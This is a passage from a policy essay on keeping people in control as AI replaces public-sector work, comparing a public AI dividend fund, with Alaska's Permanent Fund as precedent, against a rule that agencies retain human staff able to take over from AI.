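Yoshio Kamijo, Tatsuyoshi Saijo and colleagues in Japan (2017) tested whether groups make different decisions when one member represents future generations. Participants in groups of three chose between two sums of money, and the larger sum left less for the next group. In some groups, one member was asked to negotiate on behalf of later groups. Groups with such a member chose the option that was fairer to their successors 60% of the time, compared with 28% for groups without one.

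The representative could not veto anything, so the experiment is evidence that a voice alone can change a decision. But the participants were playing for small sums, and the harm to the next group was certain and easy to calculate, whereas a minister might suspect that the harm from AI will never happen. Also, no organised group had paid anyone to argue for the larger sum.

A more realistic exercise took place in the Japanese town of Yahaba, where residents helped to plan for 2060. Some took part as themselves, and others imagined that they were living in the town in 2060. The two sides then negotiated, and more than half of the measures they agreed on came from the residents who had imagined living in the future. This shows that residents can take the exercise seriously. But the groups that imagined the future may have included more persuasive people, and the whole town would pay for the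 measures, not just the residents who recommended them.

MacKenzie and Didier Caluwaerts also tested deliberation without assigned roles and found that people who had discussed climate policy with others became more willing to accept costs now in return for later benefits. Part of the gain may therefore come from the discussion itself and not from having someone represent the future. All these studies had people decide soon after talking, so they could not test for time inconsistency. It is much less certain that people would still support the costs years later, when they had to pay them.

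An experiment could give a town council a real choice about replacing some of its staff with AI, ask one member to speak for residents in 2045, and check two years later whether the council had kept to its decision.

### Which of Jacobs' conditions these bodies affect

Future-generations institutions most clearly affect Jacobs' second condition, that leaders expect a policy to bring worthwhile benefits. They produce forecasts, help officials track spending on prevention and keep reminding them of slow-developing problems. Walker's office has been mapping preventive spending with five public bodies, and 27 more have agreed to do the same. Officials who can see that a programme reduced hospital admissions have a better reason to fund the next one.

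An institution could also make leaders more confident that their successors will keep a policy. In the earlier example, a 7% yearly risk of repeal was enough to make a patient government refuse a policy that cost 10. If a commissioner's public criticism cut the risk to 5%, the expected value would rise from 8.9 to about 11, making the policy worthwhile. A small reduction in the risk of repeal could matter in a close case like this one. But nobody has shown that a commissioner has this effect, and Welsh ministers refused even to reserve money for prevention.

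Independent advice could make ministers more or less safe electorally. A minister who imposes a cost can share the blame with the independent adviser who recommended it, while a minister who does nothing may face embarrassing criticism. Both effects depend on voters hearing about the advice. Jacobs and Matthews found that non-partisan officials did little to raise support for spending, which is another reason for caution.

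Advisory bodies have the least effect on the condition concerning organised groups. In the earlier pension example, a group would try to shift its problem onto others if it had more than about a 42% chance of success, and would otherwise pay for a solution. If an adviser's criticism lowered that chance from 60% to 50%, the group would still try to shift the problem. If it lowered the chance from 45% to 40%, the group would pay. Advice can therefore change a group's behaviour only when its chance of success is already close to the threshold. A veto would have a much larger effect, so groups and legislators would fight harder to remove it.

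Even a veto might do little about AI, because employers can replace staff without a new law, and a commissioner who could block bills could not make parliament pass one. The Welsh duty has an advantage here because it covers what public bodies do as well as what legislators pass. If the Senedd let the commissioner bring legal challenges, Walker could take a council to court for handing its benefit decisions to software without considering how it could take them back. The council might win by writing a better assessment, but it would at least have to consider the question, and the companies selling the software would have to wait while it did.

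## Two AI policies tested against Jacobs' conditions

One possible measure against gradual disempowerment would require public bodies to keep people who know how to make the decisions they hand over to software. A council that wanted to take back benefit decisions, for example, would need such people. A better-known idea is to tax AI companies and put the money into a public fund that pays every citizen a dividend. Both measures would cost money now to protect people later, but they differ in who pays and in what they protect.

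### Proposals for a public AI fund

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders released a bill that would take half the shares of every AI company with at least $200 million in annual AI sales, as a one-time tax due within 90 days of the law passing. The summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* puts the fund's value at $7 trillion. The fund would pay out 5% of that each year, starting with a little over $1,000 for everyone in the country. The president would nominate seven commissioners from a bipartisan list to vote the shares on the public's behalf.

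AI companies have suggested milder versions. OpenAI's fund would buy a diversified mix of assets in AI and the wider economy, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as "early and exploratory". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that taxes on relevant companies could finance a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). President Trump has also talked about giving the public a stake.

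The British MP Liam Byrne proposes a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026). Canada, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and the UK have begun planning AI-focused funds, according to Fortune (2026), but a fund that backs a national AI industry need not pay citizens anything. Proposals for a levy on computing power are less developed. *The Intelligence Dividend* (Valenti, 2026) suggests a public royalty on AI that involves large data centres, but Valenti is a private individual without official backing.

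The Sanders bill would not let the fund sell its shares, so the money for citizens would have to come from company dividends. Sanders admitted that many AI companies are not profitable. A 5% payout on $7 trillion is $350 billion a year. Because companies normally pay the same dividend on every share, they would also have to pay their other shareholders $350 billion. An article for the LPE Project, a website on law and political economy, argues that a fund this large could regularly sell shares without losing its influence. Those sales would provide the cash for citizens.

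### A fund that saves and a fund that pays at once

The Sanders bill is hardly a policy investment in Jacobs' sense. Investors would lose half their shares within three months and citizens would get money soon afterwards, so it would mainly move wealth between people alive today. A fund that saved for years before paying citizens would fit better.

In an invented country with 10 million adults, AI companies have sales of $100 billion a year and pay a 5% levy on them, which puts $5 billion a year into a fund. In this example, sales do not grow, the fund earns 5% a year after inflation, and the levy ends after ten years. The fund then pays out 4% of its value each year.

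| | Save the whole levy | Pay out half the levy each year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly payment per adult, years 1–10 | nothing | $250 |
| Fund after ten years | $63 billion | $31 billion |
| Yearly payment per adult from year 11 | $252 | $126 |

Voters would wait through two or three elections before the saving fund paid them anything. The other fund would pay them before the first election, which should make politicians more reluctant to raid it. But early payments leave less money for later ones. With the earlier example's 7% yearly risk of repeal, the saving fund's expected payment in year 11 is about $122 per adult. The other fund would pay $126 even if early payments removed that risk completely. Paying early therefore adds little to people's later income, but it gives them $250 a year in the meantime and makes the law more likely to pass.

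### Alaska's fund after 50 years

Alaska has the closest precedent. In 1969, a year after oil was discovered on its northern coast, the state earned a record $900 million from oil leases. In 1976 voters approved a constitutional amendment that puts at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and lease income into a permanent fund (Lester, 2025, *The (Im)permanent Fund Dividend*). The fund has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982.

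The Alaska Permanent Fund held $91.9 billion at the end of June 2026 (Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal*, 2026). Its investments have earned $114.5 billion since 1977, and the state has spent $51.4 billion of that on dividends and public services (Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, *APFC Releases the 2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review*, 2026). The 2026 dividend pays nearly 600,000 people $1,000 each, plus $200 for energy costs (Newsroom America, *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026).

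As oil production fell, politicians became interested in spending the fund's earnings. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could use some of the earnings for the budget, and both sides claimed to be protecting the dividend. Supporters wrote "Vote no and lose your dividend" in the official pamphlet, which the Alaska Legislature has kept online. Jay Hammond, who had helped create the fund as governor, warned against letting politicians spend the money. About 83% of voters rejected the proposal.

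In 2016, Governor Bill Walker cut dividends without asking voters. Facing a large deficit, he used his veto to reduce the money for them from $1.362 billion to $696 million, according to the court ruling on FindLaw. Each resident received $1,022 instead of $2,052, according to BIEN's *Survey shows support for Permanent Fund Dividend amid continued legal controversy*. Three current and former legislators sued, but the state's Supreme Court upheld the veto, so the dividend now depends on each year's budget. A poll reported in September 2016 and listed in McFarland (2016) found that Walker's popularity had fallen. Mike Dunleavy promised larger dividends and won the governorship in 2018.

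Even Governor Dunleavy has struggled to get the larger payments he wanted. The $1,000 dividend of 2025 was the smallest ever after inflation, according to KTOO's *Hey Alaskans, it's time to file for your PFD* (2026). For 2026 he proposed about $3,600, which would have used about half of the state's main savings. A House committee raised the figure to $3,800, but Senate leaders wanted to repair schools that one of them described as "literally falling apart" in KTOO's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026). Legislators settled on $1,000 in an election year, so they do not always choose larger payments, even when those are popular.

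The fund itself has lasted much better than the dividend. The constitution bars legislators from spending about 80% of the fund's value. A 2018 law also caps the yearly withdrawal, although the Alaska Senate's *Protecting the Permanent Fund and Following the Law* discusses whether that cap binds later legislatures. The fund now supplies most of the state's general-purpose revenue, and dividends take only about $0.6 billion of its $4 billion commitment for the current year. Neglect can also shrink the fund. Last year legislators did not approve a $1.5 billion transfer to protect the savings from inflation.

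The state of Alaska already owned its oil, so saving part of the money meant spending less of a windfall. An AI fund would lack this advantage because AI companies' shares belong to investors who would fight to keep them.

### A rule that keeps people able to take over

Existing rules on human decisions mostly concern who checks or approves a result. The EU AI Act's oversight duty, for example, sets no minimum number of people who must be able to do the work unaided. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to plan how they would leave a technology supplier that supports a critical function. A bank can meet that duty by planning to switch to another supplier's software.

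Aviation and nuclear power have stricter rules. American airline captains must pass a check or train in a simulator every six months. Nuclear plants must keep a minimum number of licensed operators on each shift and retest them regularly. In both industries, unlike with a slow-onset risk, a failure could kill people at a particular moment.

There is some evidence that people lose skills when machines take over. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the change and 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients could explain part of the fall. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found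 that their hand-flying had held up fairly well, but their ability to keep track of the plane's position and plan ahead had weakened more. The second finding is more worrying for a benefits office, because its work is almost entirely judgement.

Good figures on the cost of spare staff are scarce, so this example uses invented ones. A benefits agency employs 1,000 caseworkers at $60,000 a year each, and AI could do all their work for $10 million a year. The law requires the agency to keep 200 caseworkers, who decide a fifth of the cases without AI so that they stay in practice. They cost $12 million a year, and AI handles the other cases for $8 million. In total the agency spends $20 million a year, compared with $10 million under full automation and $60 million before AI.

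Suppose a cyberattack or court ruling forces the agency to switch the AI off. If each trained caseworker can train one more every six months, a staff of 200 can grow to 1,000 within 18 months. An agency that had kept only 20 would need three years. If each extra year of disruption costs claimants and the government $200 million, the rule saves $300 million per shutdown. It pays for itself if the yearly chance of a shutdown is above about 3.3%.

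At a yearly chance of 1%, the expected saving is only $3 million, and the government pays the other $7 million to be able to change its mind. Someone who takes gradual disempowerment seriously might think that is cheap, but a finance minister who does not would consider it a waste.

### Cost, risk and reversal compared

| Step | Public AI fund | Rule on human capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Cost now | Shares or a levy from AI companies, and perhaps higher prices | Savings that public bodies give up |
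| Later benefit | Income for citizens if AI companies do well | Public bodies can withdraw AI and keep working |
| Electoral risk | Low, because voters get money | Low, because few voters notice, but little reward |
| Certainty of return | Depends on AI profits and later budgets | Fairly good for breakdowns, poor for a gradual loss |
| Who can shift or block the cost | Companies can lobby or raise prices | Finance ministries can leave posts empty |
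| Ease of reversal | Hard to abolish, easy to trim | Easy, often without a vote |

The fund does surprisingly well on Jacobs' condition that leaders expect a return, because its payments would rise and fall with the need for them. If AI disappoints, the dividends will be small but few workers will need them, and if it takes over much of the economy, the shares should be worth a great deal. A politician who doubts the forecasts could therefore still support the fund. The match is imperfect, since the profits might go to foreign companies, or to retailers and banks that use cheap AI and that the tax doesn't cover.

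A fund that held only AI shares would also be very risky. An adviser to Alaska's fund told legislators that it would be "irresponsible" to put all the money into the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, partly because seven technology stocks make up about a third of its value (KMXT (2026)). According to the summary of the Sanders bill, the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if share prices fell. But people who relied on the payments would also lose income.

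The fund does poorly on the condition about organised groups. AI companies have money and lawyers, and the Senate's 60-vote hurdle helps them. Roll Call thought the Sanders bill was unlikely to pass under Republican control, and the Democratic victory in November does not remove that hurdle or the president's veto. Companies might accept a small levy to avoid a large one, much as American employers accepted higher payroll taxes in 1977. According to Valenti, Neil Rimer, an investor in Anthropic, said that redistribution would be "either ... voluntary or ... involuntary", but that threat works only if companies believe it.

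The rule on human capacity faces weaker opposition. In the example, AI suppliers would lose a fifth of one contract, while public-sector unions would gain jobs. The danger comes from inside government, because a ministry short of money can stop replacing the caseworkers who leave. The ministers who saved the money may have left their posts before the caseworkers are needed.

### Making the policies last and spread

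Levin and colleagues propose three questions for designing policies that later governments will keep: what makes a policy hard to reverse from the start, what builds support for it over time, and what widens the group that supports it. They consider growing and widening support necessary, and immediate protection useful but not essential if support grows quickly.

A transfer of shares would be harder to reverse than a levy. A government can lower a tax rate in any budget, but handing shares back to investors would be a conspicuous gift. Levin and colleagues are wary of single large changes, though, because new governments often undo them, and taking half of an industry in 90 days would be such a change. A levy that started small and rose on a fixed schedule would suit their approach better. The rule on human capacity could get some early protection from agreements with staff unions or from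 supplier contracts that commit the agency to keeping its reserve staff for several years.

Levin and colleagues use American health insurance as an example of how a policy can gain support over time. A tax exemption for prepaid hospital plans in the 1930s looked like a minor detail, but membership of the Blue Cross plans grew from 600,000 in 1937 to more than 15 million in 1945. Employers, doctors and patients came to depend on private insurance, which made a public system harder to introduce. A dividend could build support in the same way. Lester reports that around 81% of Alaskans say their state's dividend improves their lives.

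Most people see no advantage from a staffing rule until something breaks. In May 2021 a ransomware attack shut down the computer systems of Ireland's health service, and hospital staff went back to paper. If an agency kept paying benefits through a similar failure, the rule would gain some supporters. But that support would come from a sudden event, and might fade if the systems then worked well for ten years.

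The rule should do better than the dividend at widening its support. Levin and colleagues warn against policies whose first beneficiaries gain by keeping others out. A dividend from a fixed pot has this problem because every new recipient reduces everyone else's share. Alaska's original plan paid residents more for each year they had lived in the state. Two newcomers sued, and the US Supreme Court struck the plan down in 1982. An American AI fund would also do nothing for workers in countries without large AI companies.

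A staffing rule can spread from benefits offices to hospitals and courts without anyone losing a dividend. Levin and colleagues also recommend coalitions of people with different motives, which here could include unions that want the jobs, security officials who worry about cyberattacks, and the many claimants who would like to speak to a person. Governments could begin without a new law by adding the requirement to agencies' existing emergency plans, since officials can change such details more easily than legislators can agree on broad goals.

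### Income or influence

The fund would protect income, but its effect on human influence depends on its design. Under the Sanders bill, commissioners with half of the votes could block a shareholder resolution but not pass one alone. Sanders told reporters that the commissioners could work to stop decisions that would lead to widespread job losses. But shareholders in an AI developer have no vote at a bank or retailer that uses its software to replace staff.

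Citizens would also have only indirect control over the commissioners, through the president and the Senate. If elections came to matter less, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, the commissioners would answer mainly to whoever held power, while the government owned half of the country's most important companies. OpenAI's diversified fund would avoid that concentration and be a safer investment, but its stakes in AI companies would probably be too small to influence them much.

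The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* raises a different problem, that taxpayers would depend on the success of companies that displace workers. A voter who receives $1,000 a year from AI profits has a reason to oppose rules that slow AI down, including the rule on human capacity. Alaska avoided much of this problem by investing its oil money elsewhere, so a bad year for oil does not directly cut the fund's value.

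Alaska is also some evidence against the fear that governments ignore citizens whose taxes they do not need. The state has no income tax and relies heavily on its fund, yet its residents vote, sue and punish governors over the dividend. But they still have other sources of power, including their labour and the protection of federal courts. Their disputes are also mostly about the size of the dividend, and people could win those disputes every year while losing their say over everything else.

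The staffing rule protects a narrower kind of influence more directly. An agency that can work without AI can reject a supplier's terms, obey a court that forbids the system, or respond to voters who want people back in charge. The rule would not preserve all the influence that the 1,000 caseworkers had. If 200 of them refused to carry out an unlawful instruction, the AI could process their cases instead. The rule keeps it possible to return to human staff but does little to restrain a government that does not want to.

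### What would most improve each policy's chances

Greater electoral safety would do little to help the fund, because voters would probably like it already. Institutional design matters more. Starting with a small levy would give the companies less reason to fight, and an automatic payout would protect the dividend from the yearly bargaining that has shrunk Alaska's. The managers of Alaska's fund want to merge its two accounts into one, which would protect it from inflation automatically and extend constitutional protection to 95% of its value (Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation). Legislators would still decide how to divide the yearly withdrawal, so the merger would protect the savings but not the dividend.

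The best way to make the return on the human-capacity rule more certain would be to require a result instead of a number of staff. The law could extend the yearly test described earlier for a tax office, in which staff work without AI, to every agency and set a pass mark of, say, a fifth of normal cases in a week. Auditors could publish the outcome. An agency that had lost too many staff would fail publicly long before an emergency, and ministers would have evidence that the spending was having an effect. Agencies would be tempted to prepare specially for the test, so auditors should choose the week.

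The fund could also pay for the staff. In the example, the saving fund pays out about $2.5 billion a year from year 11, and 1% of that would cover the rule's cost in two agencies of the size described. Each adult would give up about $2.50 a year. If the law fixed that share from the beginning, funding for caseworkers would not have to compete with dividends and schools in every budget.
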